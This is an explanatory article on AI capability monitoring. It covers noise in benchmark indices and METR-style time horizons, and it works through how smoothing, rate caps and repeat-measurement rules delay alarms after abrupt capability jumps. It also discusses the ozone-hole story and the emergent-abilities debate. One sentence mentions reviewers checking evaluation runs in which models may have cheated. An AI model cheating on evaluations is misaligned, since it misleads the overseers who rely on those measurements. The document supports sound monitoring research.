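# How noise suppression in AI monitoring can hide abrupt capability jumps

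## What do AI capability indicators measure, and where does their noise come from?

AI capability monitoring means repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do, so that people notice promptly when the systems become much more able or start to improve faster. Monitors track indicators, which are numbers that stand for capability, such as a test score or an index. Every indicator has noise, meaning variation that does not come from a change in capability. To suppress noise, monitors can replace each reading with an average of recent readings or with a fitted trend (smoothing), limit how far a published index may move in one update (a rate cap), or count an alarm only after two or more readings above the threshold (a repeat-measurement rule). These methods prevent false alarms, but they can also hide a real, abrupt gain for a while. How long they hide it depends partly on what the indicators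 measure and how noisy they are.

### Benchmarks and the index built from them

The basic instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run benchmarks on new models and publish the results, and outside groups run their own. A single benchmark covers only a narrow band of difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that two models of very different ability can both score 0% if the test is too hard for them, or both score 100% if it is too easy. The test separates models only between those scores, and models now move through that range quickly.

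To get a longer record, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together from models' recorded benchmark scores.

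Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on its capability index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability therefore moves the ARC-AGI score more than twice as far. The index's units are arbitrary, because Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

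Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures what a model can do. They defend using one mostly on practical grounds, and there is some evidence to support them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, against 0.79 within a category, so models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But models that do well on tests may not do well at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

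### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. The curve is the same σ as in the ECI, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D.

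A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year.

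Those figures cover tasks that a program can grade. Evidence on tasks that require judgment is patchier. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. It adds that the newest models are borderline at this task, whereas last year's clearly fell short. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

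Many people act on these numbers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, presume that METR's chart has persuaded investors, and credit it with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. AI developers have safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels or rates of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Each threshold needs a trigger, a rule for deciding from evidence whether the company has reached it. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. Outsiders sometimes check a developer's pace too, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with access to internal data, researchers at both METR and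 Anthropic remained quite unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

### Where the noise comes from

The simplest source of noise is the small number of questions in a test. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, and a test contains 100 of them chosen at random. The standard error of the score, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About one time in twenty, chance alone will put the score outside the range from 40% to 60%. Making the test four times as long only halves the error. On the ECI scale, an error of 5 percentage points near the middle of the curve corresponds to 2.5 index points if the test's curve is as shallow as WeirdML's, and to 1 index point if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's. For comparison, Lee's top three models are 2 index points apart.

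Pooling dozens of benchmarks reduces this error considerably, but Epoch AI still allows for noise beyond random sampling. It fits a separate noise term for each benchmark, starting from an assumed value of around 10 percentage points for a model in the middle of the range and revising it during the fit.

Models also produce their answers partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR runs each task six times. For a task that the model solves half the time, six runs leave a standard error of about 20 percentage points in the measured success rate. Most of that error averages out over more than 200 tasks. Repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from which tasks were chosen, because they reuse the same tasks.

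Scores also depend on the prompts and tools a model is given. A model takes an agentic test inside a scaffold, the software that passes it instructions and lets it run commands. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to one called Inspect, it ran five models on identical tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and OpenAI's o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of these shifts of 17% to 35% are no doubt run-to-run luck, since only the drops for GPT-4o and o3 were statistically significant. METR uses the same scaffold for most of its models, but many of the scores that go into the ECI come from outside sources that do not keep the scaffold constant, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

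The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR (2026) calls it the most important source of uncertainty and says it often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. The January update that changed the scaffold also enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. In a later check on Claude Opus 4.6, removing the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut its horizon from almost 12 hours to a little over 7, and a handful of research-engineering problems accounted for nearly all of the drop. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which concerns what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, contains a more extreme case, in which adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of long tasks, all entered as failures, cut the estimate from 150 minutes to around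 19.

Ho and colleagues made their index from 1,324 existing scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so a model's place on the scale depends somewhat on which tests people happened to run on it. Because Epoch AI estimates capability and difficulty together, results for a new model can also change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of older models.

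Two further sources of noise affect only the time horizon. The first is METR's human timings, which are rough. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR prepared the larger task set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the others. The second source is the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In one check, METR altered the record of Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this was a strictly better performance, the fitted horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Distortions like this are worst for the models that monitors most want to measure, the strongest ones, whose horizons lie near the edge of the task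 set.

Not all of these errors distort the trend. A mistake in the human timings affects every model, so it can raise or lower all the estimated time horizons while barely changing the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters little to a monitor tracking the rate of progress, but it can make a model appear to cross a fixed threshold, such as 40 hours, too early or too late.

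Measurements also arrive at irregular times. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In its public log from March 2025 to May 2026, the gap between batches of results ranged from one to 72 days. At the current doubling time, the horizon grows by more than half in 72 days, so neighbouring points may differ a lot even when progress is steady.

Comparing sources would help, but there are few to compare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) sampled the public record and traced 52 of the sample's 71 quantitative data points to METR's programme. A flaw in METR's task set would therefore affect all 52.

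### Jumps, accelerations and crossings

Suppose a noiseless indicator rises by 1 point per check, and a developer has set a capability threshold at 155. Progress can reach the threshold in different ways.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 150 | 151 | 152 | 160 | 161 | 162 |
| Acceleration | 150 | 151 | 152 | 154 | 156 | 158 |
| Gradual crossing | 150 | 151 | 152 | 153 | 154 | 155 |

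A jump is an abrupt rise in level between one measurement and the next. Here the indicator gains 8 points at the fourth check and then continues at its old rate. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of improvement, here from 1 point per check to 2, which gives a slope ratio (the new rate divided by the old) of 2. In the gradual crossing, the indicator reaches the threshold without any change in the underlying process.

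Noise affects them unequally. The jump departs from the old trend by 7 points immediately. The acceleration departs from it by 1 point at the fourth check, 2 at the fifth and 3 at the sixth, so an error of 2 or 3 points on each reading hides it for some time. The gradual crossing involves no change in the process, so detecting it requires a comparison with the threshold rather than a method that looks for changes.

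Whether growth looks steady or accelerating depends on the scale. A time horizon that goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 hours at equal intervals gains more hours at every step, but its doubling time is constant, so it is a straight line on the logarithmic scale that METR uses. On that scale, acceleration means a shorter doubling time. The scale can also make a modest gain in ability look like a jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

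### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm is an alarm that occurs when nothing has changed. The usual measure of how often false alarms occur is the average number of checks between them. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm it triggers.

A false alarm can lead a developer to postpone a release or spend months on safeguards the model did not need, while competitors carry on. If the alarm is late, the developer has been running a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. A regulator who acts on a false alarm may face a court challenge and will find it harder to persuade people next time. By the time a late alarm comes, the model may already be in wide use, and if its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), no order can withdraw every copy. The public bears most of the harm from late alarms, though false ones also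 deprive it of useful products and some of its willingness to believe warnings. Delay becomes more harmful as progress speeds up. At the current pace, models double their horizon during a delay of 3.6 months.

Monitors suppress noise to reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than two standard errors above its expected value. If the noise is normally distributed, chance alone will produce such a reading in about 2.3% of checks, or one in 44. With monthly checks of a single indicator, that is one false alarm in almost four years, which most organisations could tolerate. But if the monitor checks each of the ECI's 41 benchmarks separately every month, it will raise about one false alarm a month on average. No organisation can halt a release every month because of a false alarm, and staff who receive that many alarms soon stop reading them.

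Averaging reduces noise that is independent from one reading to the next. The mean of four independent readings, each with an error of 5 points, has an error of 2.5 points. Neither averaging nor repeating the same test reduces an error that all the readings share, such as an incorrect measurement of how long a task takes humans or an unlucky set of questions. An average that includes readings from before a capability jump also understates capability after the jump.

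## How much delay do smoothing, rate caps and repeat measurements add?

Suppose a monitor reads an indicator once a quarter and raises an alarm when a reading reaches 50. The indicator's true value has been 40 for years, and each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. Then capability jumps, and the true value is 60 from the next reading onwards.

An alarm on raw readings works well here. The alarm line is two standard deviations above the old level, so false alarms come about once in 44 checks, or once in 11 years. After the jump, the readings scatter around 60 and 97.7% of them reach 50, so the alarm nearly always comes at the first check. A monitor who watches dozens of indicators may still find the false alarms too frequent and decide to filter the readings. The added delay depends on the filter, and even more on whether the monitor also moves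 the alarm line.

### Four filters at the same alarm line

The simplest filter is a moving average of the last four readings. At the first check after the jump, it includes three old readings and one new one, so without noise it is (40 + 40 + 40 + 60)/4 = 45. It reaches 50 at the second check.

Exponential smoothing moves a running value part of the way towards each new reading. With a weight of 0.2, the new value is 0.2 times the reading plus 0.8 times the old value. Older readings count for less and less but never drop out entirely. When the readings jump from 40 to 60 and stay there, the smoothed value climbs from 40 to 44, 47.2, 49.8 and then 51.8, and the alarm comes at the fourth check.

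With a rate cap of 3 points per check, the published index rises towards the latest reading, reaching 43, 46, 49 and then 52, so it also crosses the line at the fourth check. A rule that requires two readings in a row above the line takes two checks.

| Checks after the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average of four | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
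| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.2 | 44 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 54.8 |
| Cap of 3 points | 43 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 | 58 |

A jump can happen at any time between two quarterly checks, so on average it comes a month and a half before the first check that could show it. The average delay is therefore about a month and a half with raw readings, four and a half months with the moving average, and ten and a half months with exponential smoothing or the cap.

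Noise changes these delays slightly. At the second check, the moving average is exactly at the alarm threshold, so it has an even chance of triggering the alarm, and the average delay is about 2.5 checks rather than 2. Exponential smoothing almost reaches the threshold at the third check, and its average delay is about 3.7 checks. The delay from the rate cap depends on the published index's value at the time of the jump. If the index started at 41 instead of 40, it would need only three updates.

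A smaller jump takes longer to detect. If the true value rises to 52, still above the line, the moving average goes 43, 46, 49, 52 and needs four checks. Exponential smoothing needs nine, which is more than two years. It reaches 49.99 at the eighth check, though, so noise in real readings will often trigger the alarm a check or two earlier. The two-in-a-row rule would still take two checks without noise. With noise, only 66% of readings around 52 reach 50, so the rule takes 3.9 checks on average, compared with 1.5 for raw readings.

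### The general formulas

Let J be the size of the jump and h the height of the alarm line above the old level. After k new readings, a moving average of m readings has risen by kJ/m. Exponential smoothing with weight λ closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap at each reading, so after k readings it has risen by J(1 − (1 − λ)^k). Setting each rise equal to h and solving for k gives the delays below, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number.

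| Filter | Checks until the alarm, without noise |
|---|---|
| Average of the last m readings | ⌈m × h/J⌉ |
| Exponential smoothing, weight λ | ⌈ln(1 − h/J) / ln(1 − λ)⌉ |
| Cap of c points per update | ⌈h/c⌉ |
| r readings in a row | r |

All four assume that the jump is larger than h. A smaller jump sets off an alarm only if noise pushes the readings up to the line, and smoothing removes most of that noise. With noise included, the average wait under the two-in-a-row rule is (1 + p)/p² checks, where p is each reading's independent chance of reaching the line. After the jump to 60, p is 0.977 and the average wait is 2.1 checks. Before any jump, p is 0.023 and the average wait is about 1,980 checks, or almost 500 years between false alarms.

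For the two kinds of average, the delay depends on h/J, the share of the jump needed to reach the line, so larger jumps reach it sooner. Under the rate cap, the size of the jump, J, does not affect the delay. Jumps to 52, 60 and 100 all produce the same published index for the first four updates: 43, 46, 49 and 52. At the fifth update, the index levels off for the jump to 52 but keeps rising for the other two. It would need 20 updates, or five years, to reach 100.

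A rate cap hides the size of a jump as well as delaying the alarm. Under a cap of 3 points a quarter, an abrupt rise followed by a flat stretch appears as a steady climb, which looks like an acceleration. Smoothing hides less, because anyone who knows the weight can undo it. If the previous smoothed value has a weight of 0.8 and the index moves from 40 to 44, the latest reading must have been (44 − 0.8 × 40)/0.2 = 60. But while a cap is binding, readers can't work out the actual reading unless the publisher also releases the raw numbers.

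AI indicators are seldom flat before a jump, so the delay during a steady climb matters too. During such a climb, a four-reading moving average lags the true value by one and a half readings, and exponential smoothing with weight 0.2 lags it by four, regardless of how fast the indicator rises. With quarterly readings, the exponentially smoothed value would therefore cross a threshold a year after the true value did.

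A capped index keeps up with growth slower than the cap but falls further and further behind faster growth, so capping does the most harm when progress has sped up since the cap was set. A cap of 50% a quarter on a published time horizon, for example, would have looked generous against the long-run trend that METR (2026) fitted in January, whose doubling time of 196 days implies growth of about 38% a quarter. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by 78% a quarter, and after a year under the cap the published figure would be half the true one.

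### Moving the alarm line

The comparison so far has been unfair to smoothing because it uses the same alarm line for raw and smoothed readings. Averaging four readings halves the noise, so a line two standard deviations above the old level for a raw reading is four above it for the average. Noise alone pushes the average over that line in only about one check in 31,600. For exponential smoothing, the standard deviation is 5 × √(λ/(2 − λ)), or 1.67 with a weight λ of 0.2. The line is then six standard deviations above the old level, and a false alarm happens in about one check in a billion. That is more protection than anyone needs, and it adds nine months of delay.

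The remedy is to lower the alarm line to match the reduced noise. Two standard deviations above 40 is 45 for the moving average and about 43.3 for exponential smoothing. The chance of a false alarm at any one check is then 2.3%, the same as with raw readings. At the first check after the jump to 60, the moving average is 45 and the exponentially smoothed value is 44, so without noise both trigger the alarm immediately. With noise, they take about 1.5 and 1.4 checks on average, compared with 1.02 for raw readings. After the jump to 52, both need two checks without noise, instead of four for the moving average and nine for exponential smoothing.

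Schemes with the same chance of a false alarm at each check may not give false alarms quite equally often, because successive smoothed values share most of their readings and their false alarms cluster. For a stricter comparison in factory quality control, Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, set the alarm lines so that every scheme gave one false alarm in 500 checks on average, then calculated how long each took to detect a change of a given size. They used lines above and below the normal level because drops matter in a factory as well as rises. In the units of the example, the upper line is at 55.5 for raw readings and 44.9 for exponential smoothing with weight 0.2.

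| Size of jump (noise has standard deviation 5) | Raw readings, checks | Smoothed, checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 54.6 | 10.5 |
| 10 points | 7.26 | 3.74 |
| 12.5 points | 3.60 | 2.88 |
| 15 points | 2.15 | 2.38 |
| 20 points | 1.22 | 1.86 |
| 25 points | 1.03 | 1.48 |

With properly placed alarm lines, smoothing detects small jumps sooner than raw readings do and large jumps later. The two take about equally long when the jump is between 2.5 and 3 times the noise. With quarterly readings, smoothing delays detection of the 20-point jump by about two-thirds of a check, or two months, but speeds up detection of the 5-point jump by 44 checks, or 11 years. In an illustrative simulation by Lucas and Saccucci, the process rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth reading. A smoothed scheme with weight 0.25 raises an alarm at the sixth reading after the change, while the raw scheme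 still has not done so when the series ends three readings later.

The objection that smoothing hides abrupt jumps applies mostly to smoothing the readings without lowering the alert threshold. I expect this mistake to be common where people set the threshold by judging what is dangerous rather than by calculating how noisy the readings are, because lowering it then looks like changing the policy.

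If the alarm line for a smoothed index is lowered to 43.3, a real but harmless rise of 4 or 5 points will also trigger an alarm. Choosing the smoothing weight likewise requires a guess about the size of the jump. For one false alarm in 500 checks, Lucas and Saccucci find that a weight of 0.12 to 0.15 is fastest for a jump of one standard deviation, about 0.36 for two, and 0.82 or more, which is hardly any smoothing, for four. The delay is also longer if noise has pushed the smoothed value far down just before the jump, because the value then has further to climb. In Lucas and Saccucci's worst case, with a weight of 0.133 and a jump of four standard deviations, the average delay rises from 2.05 checks to 3.23. They also compare exponential smoothing with CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time, and find little practical difference.

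Lowering the alarm line can shorten the delay from a two-in-a-row rule, but never to less than two checks. A line of about 44.9 would return the monitor to one false alarm in 44 checks and cut the average wait after the jump to 52 from 3.9 checks to 2.3.

### When a second reading is worth having

The figure of 500 years between false alarms under the two-in-a-row rule holds only if the two readings have independent errors. The chance that both are too high is then 0.023 × 0.023, or about one in 1,930. If the second reading repeats the whole error of the first, the chance stays at one in 44 and the rule only adds delay. If the readings share half of their error variance, the chance is about one in 250, which is better than one in 44 but nearly eight times as high as with independent errors.

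Lucas and Saccucci describe this problem in chemical plants, where measurements vary both within and between batches. Taking more samples from one batch averages out only the variation within it. Running an AI model again on the same tasks is much like taking another sample from the same batch, and it adds nothing on tasks that the model always passes or always fails. Repeat measurements also share any error in the human timings. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks, the models' estimated horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Two readings based on the old timings would agree with each other but share the same bias.

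A monitor can choose between a quick repeat measurement and an independent one. METR makes about 1,000 runs per evaluation, which in theory take a day but in practice take a week or two, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated. Repeating the evaluation on the same tasks would take up to another two weeks and would guard against broken software and unlucky runs. To guard against an unrepresentative task set, the monitor needs different tasks, which take longer to build, or another organisation's test. Waiting for the next quarterly reading on the same tasks adds a long delay, and that reading would share most of the first one's error.

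### Outlier rejection and medians

Some monitors discard readings that look impossible. Suppose the monitor in the example discards anything more than four standard deviations from the old level, which rules out readings above 60, and smooths the rest. After a jump to 70, it discards nearly every new reading, so the smoothed value stays close to 40 indefinitely. A larger jump usually shows up sooner, but this filter makes it show up later because it discards more of the new readings.

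Lucas and Saccucci examine a safer version, which leaves a single extreme reading out of the average but raises an alarm after two in a row. It takes about two checks to detect the jump to 70. They find that this version is always slower than plain exponential smoothing on data with the same share of outliers, and they advise against using it routinely. They consider frequent outliers a sign of trouble in themselves and recommend finding the cause.

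A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value of the last few. With three readings, a single freak result has almost no effect. At the first check after the jump to 60, the last three readings are 40, 40 and 60, so the median is still 40. At the second they are 40, 60 and 60, and the median rises to 60. For an odd number m of readings, the delay is (m + 1)/2 checks, whatever the size of the jump. Unlike a rate cap, the median shows the full height of the jump once it responds. A median of three reaches the alarm line exactly when at least two of the last three readings do, so it works like a slightly looser version of the two-in-a-row rule. Its false alarm rate is about one check in 650, again assuming the errors are independent.

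### What the delay means in capability

Developers keep improving their models while an alarm is delayed. If an indicator doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/D) during a delay of d months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, a six-month delay gives a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. A time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 86 hours, more than two working weeks. On the older trend, with a doubling time of 196 days, the factor would have been 1.9. A delay that was acceptable when the monitoring was designed may therefore be too long now.

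The filters in the example add delay compared with raw readings, and ordinary growth continues during that delay. The moving average and the two-in-a-row rule each add one quarter, enough for growth by a factor of 1.8. Exponential smoothing and the cap each add three quarters, or a factor of 5.7. For the jump to 52, exponential smoothing adds eight quarters, or a factor of about 100. With the line properly lowered, smoothing delays detection of a 20-point jump by two-thirds of a check, or a factor of only about 1.4. The jump itself is in addition to this growth.

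Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of a model's horizon reflects a similar gain in ability, and a threefold longer horizon does not mean the model is three times as able. The flat range matters less for current models than for older ones.

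More frequent checks shorten all these delays, because each delay lasts a set number of readings, regardless of the time between them. With monthly checks, exponential smoothing at the unmoved line would take about three and a half months to reveal the jump to 60, instead of ten and a half. But false alarms would also come three times as often, and errors in readings taken closer together are less likely to be independent.

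### The Antarctic ozone hole

According to a famous story, a filter hid the Antarctic ozone hole from NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) recounts the version that circulated among statisticians. NASA had the largest collection of atmospheric data and would have discovered the hole first, but its software used robust statistical methods that suppressed the unusually low readings. In this account, NASA found the hole in its own records only after British and Japanese scientists had published. Pukelsheim asked colleagues for evidence, but nobody had any, and he wrote to NASA.

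As in the story, the team using ground measurements published first. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the loss in May 1985 from measurements at Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978.

NASA's software flagged ozone values below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong rather than deleting them, Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, told Pukelsheim. (A Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) The satellite's mapping instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, some of them bound to be faulty, and nobody had reliably recorded ozone that low before 1983.

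*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) adds a technical reason for the flag. The software calculated ozone amounts using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. The flag therefore marked the limit of what the system could measure. In May 2026, METR added a similar warning to its time-horizon page, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Both warnings covered the readings that would show an extraordinary change.

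The delays at NASA had other causes. Data processing was running about nine months behind, so the team processed the October 1983 readings only in June 1984 (July, according to McPeters's earlier letter). The number of flags then rose sharply, and according to Bhartia and McPeters the staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the ageing instrument, ruled that out, and looked for a second measurement. The only suitable one came from the South Pole station, which they had long trusted. It showed a normal 300 units, but it was wrong because the station had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station confirmed the satellite's results in October 1984. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague, where, in August 1985, it showed the first map of the hole.

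Of the 22 months between the low readings and that map, the backlog took about eight, the search for confirmation about four, and the route to publication about ten. Flagging the readings added a few days at most, and the sudden rise in flags alerted the team. The search for confirmation, which resembles a repeat-measurement rule, took far longer than the flagging. Checking against an instrument with independent errors protected NASA against a false alarm, but it also meant that a faulty instrument could contradict a correct one.

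A better second reading existed in the satellite data. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report values of around 200 units at Halley Bay and ask whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops did not manage the satellite instruments, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there passed the question to the team that did. Even if someone had, that team could not have answered until the following summer. Gavin's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), a post on the blog RealClimate, concludes that poor communication between separate groups of researchers slowed the discovery more than faith in algorithms did.

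McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but the December 1984 abstract supports their account because it predates the British paper by five months. In an oral history interview that a reader quotes below Gavin's post, Farman recalled that NASA had flagged about 70% of one October's data without anyone noticing. He agreed that NASA had not deleted the readings, but complained that nobody had set up the system to report how much data it was setting aside.

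## Do AI capabilities really appear suddenly?

In the worked example, the indicator jumped from 40 to 60 between consecutive readings. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether AI capabilities ever jump like this, partly because they use "suddenly" in different senses. A skill can appear abruptly as models get larger, partway through the training of one model, or between one released model and the next. Most of the research concerns size and training, since researchers can train many small models and inspect them as often as they like. Outside monitors mostly see released models, so the findings apply only indirectly to their work.

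### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

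Another of their examples shows how wrong a forecast could be. GPT-3 failed a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be why. Google's PaLM, which had the same general architecture but 540 billion parameters, later scored better than chance on the same test.

However, the models measured were far apart in size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. It gives no scores between 13 and 175 billion, and a skill that improved steadily over that range would have produced the same three scores. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that accuracy might look smooth if someone trained models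 of every size in between, but nobody does. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so people who use the models experience a jump even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

### How scoring can create a jump

The best-known reply is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argues that the jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, so the expected score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11% to 60%.

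| Chance that each token is right | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

As token accuracy p rises, the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, while the exact-match score barely changes at first and then rises steeply. One more percentage point of token accuracy adds 0.02 points to the score around p = 0.50 and more than 6 points around p = 0.95. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with p = 0.50 will score zero about nine times in ten, so it looks as though it cannot do the task.

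If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when every token is right, the model's score on answers of L tokens is about p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with the well-established finding that a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is −ln p. If it falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so that −ln p = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, then the score is exp(−L(N/c)^α). Plotted against the logarithm of N, the score stays flat and then climbs steeply, and the climb starts at a larger N for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real tokens are not independent, but the curve has the same shape as the published ones.

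"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden. It looked at GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, kept their answers, and changed only the scoring, from exact match to the number of token edits needed to correct each answer. Under the new scoring, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

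Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples of emergent abilities. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Both are all-or-nothing. Exact match requires every token to be right, and multiple-choice grading gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.28 to 0.31 while the strongest wrong option stays at 0.30, the mark goes from 0 to 1. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer.

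Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was improving in small models whose scores had not improved. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they dispute only some of the claimed emergent abilities, and that language models may have such abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

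Wei's blog post gives counterexamples. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself has a large kink. On some other tasks, partial-credit scores still rise sharply at the same model size.

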